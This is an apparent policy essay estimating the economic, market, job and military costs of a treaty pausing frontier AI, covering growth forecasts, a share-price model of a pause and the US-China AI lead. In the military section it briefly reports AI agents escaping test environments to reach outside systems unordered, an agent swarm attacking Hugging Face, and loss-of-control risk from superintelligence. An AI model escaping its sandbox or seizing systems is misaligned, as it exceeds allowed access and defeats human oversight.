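In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu make the fullest case for explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by at least 30 percent in a year. They argue that AI would let the workforce grow through investment, as the stock of machines already does. They estimate that an AI system able to replace one worker might cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year even if technology did not improve. If the AI workers also did research, growth could speed up further. The $15,000 estimate assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, which nobody has achieved. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds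 of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They name regulation as one thing that could prevent it, but doubt that states could coordinate for long enough.

Standard growth theory supports these forecasts once machines can do all the work. But they describe an economy that has already automated nearly everything, and regulation, the slow reorganisation of companies or the difficulty of automating physical work could delay that for decades.

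*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND Corporation study (Sytsma, 2025), comes closer to modelling a restriction. It compares an economy that uses AI only to assist people with one in which AI agents replace workers and researchers. Assistive AI adds an average of 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Agents add another 3.8 points on average, but the median is 2.6 because a minority of simulations end in explosive growth and raise the average. A country that gave up agents until 2045 would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times its annual output to make up for the loss. This is an upper estimate, since Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition costs nothing. The loss would also be smaller under most proposed treaties, because companies could keep using the agents they already have.

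### The cost of a two-year delay

Suppose that output would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and that a treaty postpones AI's contribution by two years. If AI adds 1 point, the delayed economy grows by 2 percent instead of 3 in each of those years. At the end, its output as a share of what it would have been is:

(1.02 / 1.03)² = 0.981, or about 1.9 percent lower

The table repeats this for other rates and for a ten-year delay. The dollar column uses current American output of about $90,000 per person.

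| AI adds to yearly growth | Output after a two-year delay | Output lost per American in the second year | Output after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.2% lower | $180 | 1% lower |
| 1 point | 1.9% lower | $1,800 | 9% lower |
| 8 points | 14% lower | $15,300 | 53% lower |

Acemoglu's estimate is lower than the first row of the table. Giving up the 1.5 percentage points of annual growth that Goldman Sachs estimates would leave output about 3 percent lower after two years, and giving up Sytsma's median of 2.6 points would leave it about 5 percent lower. With Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth, the two-year loss would be 25 percent, and with 30 percent growth it would be 38 percent.

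After the delay ends, both economies grow at the faster rate, so the percentage gap stays the same while the faster growth lasts. If AI's contribution has a limit, the delayed economy reaches it two years late, the gap closes, and the total loss is two years' worth of the full gain. If that limit is a 19 percent increase in output, a two-year delay costs about 38 percent of one year's output, or roughly $12 trillion for the United States. With Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent, it costs about $400 billion. Both figures exclude discounting and other growth.

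A two-year treaty could delay AI's benefits by more or less than two years. Developers could use chips stockpiled during the pause to make up some of the lost time afterward. That sudden advance, which worries safety researchers, would reduce the economic loss. But if research teams broke up and investors moved to other industries, the delay might be three years.

### How much growth could existing models provide?

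The calculation assumes that AI adds nothing to growth during the delay. That would be roughly right for Miotti's treaty but too pessimistic for MIRI's draft, which would let people keep using existing models. Guthmann (2026) asks in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* what the world would lose if frontier training stopped while companies kept adapting today's models, building software around them and reorganising their work. He found no great existing analysis of the question.

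If existing models supplied half of AI's contribution during a two-year delay, the loss would be about half as large, falling from 1.9 percent to 1 percent if AI adds 1 point to annual growth, and from 14 percent to 7 percent if it adds 8. Adoption figures suggest that businesses could still gain much from existing models. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the Census Bureau's business survey, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, AI would take about ten years to reach 80 percent of firms. The survey doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so even the 22 percent that use it probably have more to gain from existing models.

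Larger companies are further along with AI, but many have gained little from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Profit is an imperfect measure, since competition can force companies to pass the benefits on to customers. Still, if agents were already making most companies much more productive, profits should reflect some of the improvement.

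In software, some of AI's benefit may not be reaching users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The bottleneck seems to be deciding what to build, testing it and finding people who want it, which faster coding does little to speed up.

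These findings could mean that companies need time to reorganise, in which case a halt to frontier training would reduce growth little at first. They could also mean that existing models are too unreliable to use without constant supervision, and that better models would produce the gains. The software study fits both explanations, since a stronger model might learn to do the testing and product design too. The survey evidence suggests that many firms have barely started, so each explanation is probably true of some parts of the economy.

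New models matter more over a longer period. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, and businesses kept getting better equipment throughout. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a pause on AI to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most later technologies. The comparison is too harsh for a short treaty that leaves existing models in use. But a country restricted to the AI of 2026 would fall further behind each year, as one restricted to the generators of 1880 would have.

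The cost of a halt probably rises with time, as firms use up the easier gains from existing models. A short halt would give up relatively little growth. A halt lasting decades would give up nearly all the growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. By Acemoglu's estimate, it would cost almost nothing, because the gains he estimates come from the kind of AI that companies already have.

### Do small losses matter?

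Even a tiny loss of growth adds up when it affects hundreds of millions of people for many years. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the innovation economist Matt Clancy imagines that American output per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year, after which growth returns to 2 percent. Each American gains about $90 that year and, because the economy keeps the improvement, about $90 every year afterwards. Over the 25 years that an average American has left to work, and across 340 million people, this comes to $765 billion. Clancy adds $479 billion for slightly longer lives, which brings the total to about $1.2 trillion.

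In June 2026, Séb Krier applied this reasoning to a pause on AI (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier*, 2026). He argues that delay would forgo enormous cumulative value, prolong poverty and lead to more deaths, so anyone who proposes it needs very strong evidence. By Clancy's method, delaying a 1-point boost by two years would lose about 20 times the growth in his example, or roughly $15 trillion of income for Americans alone. Delaying a 0.1-point boost for as long would lose about $1.5 trillion.

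These totals assume that the gap lasts for 25 years. If AI produces only a one-time gain, the delayed economy catches up and the loss is much smaller, as in the $400 billion figure based on Acemoglu's estimate. Still, Clancy's example suggests that even a small slowdown has a cost. Supporters of a treaty have to show that its safety benefits are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and possibly many trillions.

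They can reply that output is a poor measure of how well people live. An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is already rich, and a delayed economy could still become very rich. With growth of 10 percent a year, people would be 2.6 times as rich after ten years, or 2.2 times as rich with a two-year delay. Losing the difference would hurt, but much less than losing the same amount of money would hurt people today.

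The distribution of the gains matters too. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages collapse as machines approach full automation, even while output soars. People who live on wages and own little capital could be worse off in the faster-growing economy unless governments redistributed the gains. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could bring significant gains to workers, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of output. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an economy could produce more while weakening health, social trust and people's control over their own lives.

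This weakens the argument from lost output, but output can also understate what AI is worth. Ruan notes that a digital service can bring immense benefits at a price close to zero, so national accounts may barely include those benefits. Clancy's total also includes longer life, which most people would value whatever happened to wages. Because output doesn't measure welfare, there is good reason to distrust any single figure for the loss, but this doesn't mean the true loss is small.

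### How would poorer countries fare?

Restricting AI would cost rich countries the most dollars, but poor countries could still suffer much of the harm. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar means 90 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $90,000. If AI-driven growth would have lifted 100 million people out of extreme poverty, delaying it by two years would add 200 million person-years of extreme poverty.

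Poorer countries might also benefit from AI more slowly. Ruan cites research showing that countries at different income levels vary sharply in how many jobs AI could affect and how ready they are to use it. New frontier models would probably add less to growth in the first few years where fewer people work in offices and fewer businesses have reliable computing. Existing models could still help with translation, teaching and farming advice, and would probably become cheaper as businesses learned to run them more efficiently. A short treaty that left these models available might therefore cost poor countries little growth at first.

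A long treaty would be harder on poorer countries. Much of their growth comes from adopting technologies that richer countries have already developed, so if invention slowed, they would eventually get fewer new crops, medicines and cheap machines.

But faster AI may not help them. Many poor countries rely on supplying inexpensive labour, and AI that made labour abundant everywhere could remove that advantage while the profits went to owners of chips and models elsewhere. If so, a delay would give their governments time to find other sources of income. Either way, these countries would have little say in how long the delay lasted, because MIRI's draft gives vetoes only to the United States and China.

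## What would happen to markets, investment and jobs?

Lost growth builds up over years, but share prices would fall as soon as investors expected a treaty, and companies would start cancelling orders for chips and data centres shortly afterwards. The size of this shock depends first on how much those companies are spending and how much of that money they have borrowed.

### Spending and debt

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $131 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Sarah Myers West's testimony to the US Senate. West helps lead the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry. Blockport's *Hyperscaler AI Capex Could Add Up to 3% to U.S. GDP* reports that Morgan Stanley expects five large technology companies to invest $805 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure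 is about twice the previous year's and about 2.6 percent of American output, though some of the money pays for data centres abroad.

The companies used to pay for most of this out of revenue. Morgan Stanley now expects them to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but to generate only half of that in cash, so they are borrowing. Myers West counts $121 billion of new debt in 2025. In 2026 the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud data centres, have issued more than $350 billion in bonds, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. Investors charge a premium of about 1.15 percentage points on AI-linked debt, compared with 0.78 on similarly rated debt overall. The small gap suggests that lenders don't expect many defaults. That expectation is reasonable for companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose older businesses would keep earning money under a treaty.

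Other borrowers are less secure. Technology companies often finance data centres through separate legal entities, whose debts do not appear on the companies' balance sheets. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, supply a growing share of the money. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, warned in May 2026 that such funds lack transparency and are willing to lend to weaker borrowers. OpenAI has made deals worth over $1 trillion with its suppliers, including $300 billion with Oracle. A treaty that ended frontier training would remove much of the need for the compute it has agreed to buy. If OpenAI then failed to pay, the losses would spread to its suppliers, their lenders, and the pension funds that invest in both.

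### Would stopping AI stop the American economy?

On 3 May 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He added that AI had accounted for 75 percent of growth in the first quarter. The figure seems to be based on investment in computing equipment, software and research, which contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2 percent (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

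This overstates AI's share, because it includes all software and corporate research, not just AI. It also ignores imports. Gross domestic product measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imported equipment, and Asian factories make much of the hardware in American data centres. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimate that AI investment added 0.73 percentage points after subtracting imports, about a third of that quarter's growth (2.1 percent in later data). Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. Without that subtraction, AI's contribution would have been 1.18 points, or more than half of growth.

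AI's contribution to growth after imports was smaller in other periods. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, puts it at "basically zero" for 2025. Imported parts make up about 75 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from this growth as investment in computers and software added. He does not count the construction of data centres and power stations separately. American workers do most of that work, so AI's total contribution was probably still positive.

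If AI investment had stayed level in the first quarter, the economy would still have grown, but by about 1.4 percent instead of 2.1, a third less. A treaty could do more harm by making investment fall. In the extreme case, all $805 billion of spending would disappear. If three quarters of that money would have been spent on imports, American production would fall directly by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent. If none of it would have been, production would fall directly by 2.6 percent, enough for a serious recession.

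Sacks also inferred from Morgan Stanley's forecast that AI spending could add about 2.5 percentage points to growth in 2026. That is roughly the whole $805 billion as a share of output, but only the increase over the previous year counts towards growth. That increase is about $400 billion, or 1.3 percent of output, and subtracting imports would lower the contribution further.

By September, Sacks was making a different argument. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. This was an odd question from someone who thought a slowdown would stop the economy, though he may only have wanted to expose the companies as insincere. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, his main argument against a pause is that China would race ahead.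 That objection is stronger than his economic one, at least against a unilateral pause.

### A model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a pause would affect share prices. In his scenario, an international agency enforces strict limits on AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. The freed compute becomes cheaper, which encourages more use of existing models. When the pause ends, regulation holds progress to half its unrestricted rate.

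McCluskey also assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. He presents this more as what investors would believe in 2028 than as his own forecast. He estimates that with a pause, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, would fall 27.8 percent at once and still be down 17.6 percent after a year. The table shows his central results by sector.

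| Sector | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | 69% | 64% |
| Chip companies | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Hyperscalers | 34% | 24% |
| Companies outside AI | 12% | 0.6% |

Shares in companies outside AI would fall at first, because investors would panic and some would have to sell to repay loans. The shares would then recover almost completely, helped by lower interest rates, which make future profits worth more today. McCluskey expects rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without one.

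In this model, the length of the pause has little effect on the immediate fall, which is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. Most of the loss comes from what investors expect after the pause. With a two-year pause, AI revenue reaches $26 trillion by 2040, more than five years later than it would have without one. The delay is longer than the pause because regulation keeps progress slow long after the pause ends. If progress resumed at 75 percent of its unrestricted rate instead of 50 percent, the immediate fall would be 24.5 percent.

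Two other assumptions matter more: how much of economic growth depends on AI, and how much of AI's value depends on training new frontier models. The S&P 500 falls by 18.9 percent with low values for both, and by 35.9 percent with high values. None of McCluskey's published variations starts from the modest growth that Acemoglu or Jones expects. Investors who expected such modest growth would have paid less for AI shares, so they would lose less.

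This model is the work of one investor, McCluskey, who calls some of its assumptions "fairly arbitrary". He built it partly to protect his own portfolio, which is heavy in AI shares, and he has also donated to groups preparing for a pause. The model's parts don't fit together well. One line of the output implies that AI companies lose $840 trillion in value, more than ten times the model's total value for all the companies in the table, so the percentage falls can't follow directly from the revenue forecast. The falls are best read as a rough idea of how markets might react if investors had come to expect explosive growth.

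One reader objected that McCluskey seems to confuse the stock market with the economy, since money that leaves AI goes to its next-best use. Some evidence suggests that AI is taking resources from other industries. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres displaced home building. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. A pause would make builders, electricity and credit available for other projects.

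But high interest rates and tariffs have also discouraged investment outside AI, so builders who leave data centres may find fewer houses to build than the objection implies. And while an electrician can move to wiring a hospital within a month, a warehouse full of AI chips has few other uses.

### What would falling share prices cost?

In McCluskey's scenario, AI revenue falls by only 2 percent in the first year of the pause, from $930 billion to $911 billion, and grows by a third in the second. Frontier laboratories still lose 69 percent of their value, because their shareholders had bought in expecting decades of rapid growth. That loss of expected profit can differ greatly from the loss to society.

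Some of the profits that AI companies lost would be gains for other people. If the best models stop improving, cheaper competitors can catch up and force prices down. The Brussels Times reports that DeepSeek charges $0.14 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) using one of its models, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. If competition forced OpenAI to cut its price, its shareholders would lose the amount its customers saved on what they already buy.

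Share prices can also understate the loss. A patient may value a new drug far more than it costs, and that difference never appears in any company's profits. The main benefit of a treaty, a lower risk of human extinction, is missing from share prices too. Shares pay nothing after extinction, so an investor has little reason to pay more for them when it becomes less likely.

A crash would still do damage, because people spend less when their savings shrink. Myers West estimates that consumers would cut their spending by about $35 billion for every $1 trillion that share prices lost. McCluskey's immediate loss of $20 trillion would therefore reduce spending by about $700 billion a year, or 2.3 percent of American output. If share prices recovered as he expects, the reduction would be about 1.4 percent after a year. These estimates are high because foreigners own some of the shares. Econbrowser's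 *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) suggests an effect of similar scale, in which a fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 over the second half of 2026 would take about two thirds of a percentage point off growth. Weaker consumer spending could therefore cost the United States more than the cancelled data centres would.

Debt would largely determine whether this became a deep recession. The S&P 500 lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 was short and mild. A similar fall in 2008 came with a banking crisis, and the recession was much worse. A treaty signed after several more years of borrowing would be more dangerous to the financial system than one signed now. The Federal Reserve could limit the damage by cutting interest rates, and it could cut them further if data centres were no longer pushing up the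 prices of chips and electricity.

AI shares might also crash without a treaty. Myers West cites an estimate that a collapse of the AI boom could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth, about as much as shareholders would lose under McCluskey's pause. She also cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which nearly 40 percent of companies said AI had cut their costs by significantly less than they expected. If investors have overestimated AI, a treaty would only bring forward losses that were coming anyway, so critics should not count all of them as its cost.

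### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training in 2026. No published figures appear to separate the effect of these pauses on revenue from the effects of other changes at the two fast-growing companies. Neither company had publicly traded shares at the time, so there was no daily share price. The wider economy showed no obvious damage. Rainey reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent between July and September, but OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, too late to affect that figure much.

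The lack of visible damage is weak evidence about a treaty's effects. A laboratory that stops training can keep selling the models it has released, so its revenue might not fall until customers expected a new model and didn't get one. Suppliers also had little reason to cancel a data centre that would take years to build, because they expected training to resume soon. A treaty lasting years would change that expectation, and in McCluskey's model, changes in expectations move share prices.

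Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that slower development could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but might let its rivals catch up. A treaty that also bound those rivals would prevent this. The voluntary pauses may therefore overstate the risk to a single company's market share under a treaty, and they provide almost no evidence about the effect on investment.

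### Jobs lost and jobs kept

The most direct job losses would be in construction. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, counted nearly 2,800 American data centres that companies had announced or begun building by December 2025. It expects them to create 4.7 million temporary jobs and nearly 700,000 permanent ones, Bove reports. The American construction industry employs only about 8 million people, so the 4.7 million must be spread over many years or include jobs at suppliers. Companies will also not build every data centre they announce. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times.

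Each data centre provides about 250 permanent jobs. Researchers at the Brookings Institution find that the local economic benefits of a large data centre decline substantially once the builders leave. Most of the builders would have needed new work within a few years anyway, but a treaty would make them look for it sooner and all at once. Many of the lost manufacturing jobs would be in Asia.

More Americans could lose their jobs as consumers spend less. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about 1 percentage point when output falls 2 percent below its normal path. By that rule, the drop in spending implied by McCluskey's figures would put one to two million Americans out of work if the government did nothing to help. Many of them would be restaurant, shop and hotel workers with no connection to AI.

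A treaty would also protect some workers from losing their jobs to AI. American employers blamed AI for 55,000 layoffs in 2025, about 5 percent of the total, according to Myers West. This is an unreliable measure of displacement, because some companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and others may use AI to avoid hiring without laying anyone off. Sacks, by contrast, credits AI with many of the 172,000 jobs that the United States added in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. One month of hiring is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, and if many of those jobs are in construction, they will disappear when the building ends.

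Whether a delay helps workers depends on what happens to the people AI replaces. Suppose a two-year pause puts a million people out of work for six months on average, a loss of 500,000 years of work. Suppose also that without the pause, AI would have displaced 250,000 more people each year. If those people would never have worked again, the pause preserves 500,000 years of work by the time it ends, which offsets the loss, and the gain keeps growing afterwards. If they would each have found a new job within six months, the pause mostly postpones their unemployment and does little to make up for the million jobs lost immediately.

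Political pressure would probably favour ending the pause early, because builders who lose their jobs when data centres close will know that the treaty was the reason, while accountants who would have lost theirs to a better model in 2029 may never know that the treaty protected them.

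## What military advantage would a country give up?

A country could recover from most of the economic losses a treaty would cause, but it might not recover from losing its military advantage if a rival used the delay to gain power over it. The size of that danger depends on which military uses of AI need new frontier models, how far ahead the leading country is, and whether its rivals stop too.

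### Which military uses need new frontier models?

Cyber operations are probably the military use that most needs more capable AI models. Finding a flaw in a network and writing code to exploit it are largely programming tasks, and each generation of models has been better at programming. Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in India, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recently escaped their test environments and gained access to real outside systems. Nobody had ordered them to, but an army could direct similar models at chosen targets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts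 the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but shows no calculation.

MIRI's draft would let armed forces keep their existing models, so they would give up only the abilities that new models would add. The existing models would also become less useful for attack over time, because defenders could use them to find and fix flaws in their own software. Without a treaty, each new model gives its first owner a few months to find flaws that others cannot. A mutual limit would take that advantage away from the leading country, but it would also prevent a rival from gaining the same advantage by getting a better model first.

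Autonomous weapons depend on frontier models much less. In Ukraine, both armies have used small drones that can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. The software has to run on a cheap computer inside the drone, so the model must be small. Suppose that it performs 10^11 operations on each image, that training takes three times as many, and that developers show it a million images a hundred times each. Training then takes:

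3 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/300 of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require permission. Software that coordinates thousands of drones might need a more general model, but a treaty on frontier AI would leave most drone warfare as it is. It would therefore do little about swarms of fully autonomous weapons, one of Amodei's own fears. In January 2026 he named them among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

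Intelligence agencies could also keep most of what they have. Software that spots vehicles in satellite pictures needs little compute, and existing general-purpose models can translate and summarise intercepted messages. Agencies would give up better models, which might connect scraps of evidence across millions of documents. Secrecy could be a bigger problem, because MIRI's draft puts all but the smallest chip clusters under monitoring. An agency would have to run much of its most secret work on chips that foreign inspectors were watching.

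Existing models can draft supply schedules and play out war games for military planners. Stronger ones would probably plan better, but commanders have few ways to check a plan before a war starts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that AI is poorly suited to tasks that require empathy and an understanding of context. He thinks an AI that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne's concern may apply less to today's models, which were trained on a great deal of writing about human irrationality, but no army has tested one in a nuclear crisis.

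Weapons research might be the largest loss over a decade or more. The draft would generally permit specialised programs, such as those that simulate the airflow over a missile or predict the strength of an alloy. But it is meant to prevent frontier training, which would be needed to build a general system able to do most of the work of a weapons laboratory. As with economic growth, the loss would start small and grow as the missing years of research added up.

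### Would the first superintelligence be decisive?

Many arguments for racing rest on the prospect of a decisive advantage, which is superiority large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Some analysts expect the first state with superintelligence to gain one. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, describe how this might happen. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each model helps build a better successor, and the leading state could pull far ahead within months. Its AI might then locate the submarines and mobile launchers that protect a rival's nuclear weapons from attack, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The rival could no longer threaten retaliation and would have to obey.

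Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think it likely that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of seven months would be worth nearly six years of ordinary progress. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a lead longer than seven months, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. Although the United States had few bombs then, and superintelligence might speed up research by much more than ten times, the example suggests that a country can be years ahead in the most powerful weapon of its time and still fail to achieve its aims.

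Slow procurement is another reason for doubt. A military still has to test, buy and produce new designs, and soldiers have to learn to use them. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, the US military can take over a year to certify an AI model. If the US lead is seven months, China would have an equally good model before American forces could use theirs. But a frightened government would probably skip some of the testing. The objection is also weakest in cyber warfare, where frontier models matter most, because cyber weapons need no factory.

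Physical limits would slow the production and deployment of other weapons, however clever the designer. A superintelligence might design a network of submarine detectors in an afternoon, but workers or robots would still need to build thousands of them and place them across the oceans. China may be better placed to do this work. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

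Rivals could also copy a country's AI before the country had used its advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, since a spy who copies a model's files gets the result of all its training at once.

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle to overcome, because an attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose that a country has 100 hidden launchers and that AI lets its enemy destroy each of them with 99 percent probability. The chance that none survives is:

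0.99^100 = 37 percent

With odds like these, the attacker would more likely than not face retaliation. The calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. But a single successful cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks, even ones planned by a superintelligence. The political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh reply that an artificial superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods. On that view, people trying to predict whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas trying to predict how humans might defeat them.

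If Deudney and Singh are right, superintelligence might give a country a decisive advantage, but the country could not count on keeping control of it. A government that expects superintelligence to outwit every rival general needs a reason to think it would not outwit that government too. For AI well short of superintelligence, the obstacles make it unlikely that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

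### How far ahead is the United States?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of similarly capable models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (autumn 2026) cites this figure and adds two months, because release dates probably understate the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

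The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This leaves 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure, although the evidence on distillation is scarce.

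Other estimates are less well supported. The Cipher Brief's article, from spring 2026, puts the gap at two to three months but gives no method. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He knows the unreleased American models, but he also campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, and a narrow lead makes those controls look more urgent. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months in 2025 is near the middle of the range, so a lead of four to eight months is a reasonable basis for calculation.

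The lead may be smaller in programming, where ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies have copied the most and come closest to the frontier. Anthropic says that campaigns to extract data from its models, including one by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges, were aimed largely at coding. Since hacking is mostly programming, an overall lead of seven months could mean a shorter lead in cyber operations.

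### What would a unilateral pause do to the lead?

If the United States paused alone and China kept its present pace, each month of the pause would shorten the American lead by a month. But some of China's speed comes from copying American models, so it might slow down if there were no new ones to copy. The table shows the effect on the lead if China continues at full speed or at half speed, measured in months of progress at China's present pace.

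| Lead before the pause | 6-month pause, China at full speed | 6-month pause, China at half speed | 12-month pause, China at full speed | 12-month pause, China at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 2 ahead | US 1 ahead | China 8 ahead | China 2 ahead |
| 6 months | Level | US 3 ahead | China 6 ahead | Level |
| 8 months | US 2 ahead | US 5 ahead | China 4 ahead | US 2 ahead |

At full speed, a six-month pause uses up most or all of the lead, and a 12-month pause gives it to China in every case. At half speed, the United States stays ahead through a six-month pause and loses the lead in a 12-month pause only if it started with a lead of less than six months.

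ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not copy American developers so closely. If American developers paused, China might therefore need about seven months to catch up at its present speed, and up to 14 if it had to rely on its own research and compute. The United States would probably keep its lead through a six-month pause on either figure, but whether it would do so through a 12-month pause depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

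A milder restriction would give up less of the lead. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, each is worth about 3.25 months. A law that halved American developers' compute would then leave them with three quarters of their lead, or about 9.75 months. If distillation still erased half of that, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9.

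Delaying releases might barely reduce America's advantage over China. If American companies kept training but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it. The American lead in unreleased models might even grow. But the delay would not slow frontier development.

All these estimates assume that China keeps finding ways to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, China would take longer to overtake the United States during an American pause. China would also lose less from the pause, because it would already be relying on its own work.

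The argument that a small lead in AI would be decisive applies equally to both countries. If a four-month lead would let China dominate the world, then the United States, with a longer lead, should already be close to dominating it. If a few months are not decisive, the United States could tolerate falling behind briefly, especially since it has 16 times as much compute to help it catch up. Opponents of a pause can answer this only by arguing that the coming months will matter far more than the past ones because AI is about to start improving itself quickly. That is possible, but that is also when racing is most likely to end in a loss of control.

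### What changes when both countries stop?

A mutual limit can preserve the leader's advantage by holding each country at its current level. Under MIRI's draft, American forces would keep their existing models, and China could not catch up by training larger ones. The gap might still narrow, because the draft allows some further training of existing models and spies could steal the better ones.

A common ceiling set above the present frontier would let China catch up with the United States. The United States would reach the ceiling first and have to wait, and China would reach it some months later. A gradual limit, such as the one OpenAI has proposed on how far AI may surpass human abilities, could erase the American lead in this way if China adopted it too. American negotiators would therefore care a great deal about how high the ceiling was and whether it would rise.

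Even under a freeze, the leading country would give up the chance to widen its lead. If the United States hoped to offset China's strength in manufacturing with better AI, it would have to forgo further AI improvements while China kept its manufacturing advantage. Competition would shift towards drones, ships and missiles, which a treaty on general-purpose AI would hardly restrict. A freeze favours the country with the better models, but that country may not have the stronger armed forces ten years later.

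### The positions in autumn 2026

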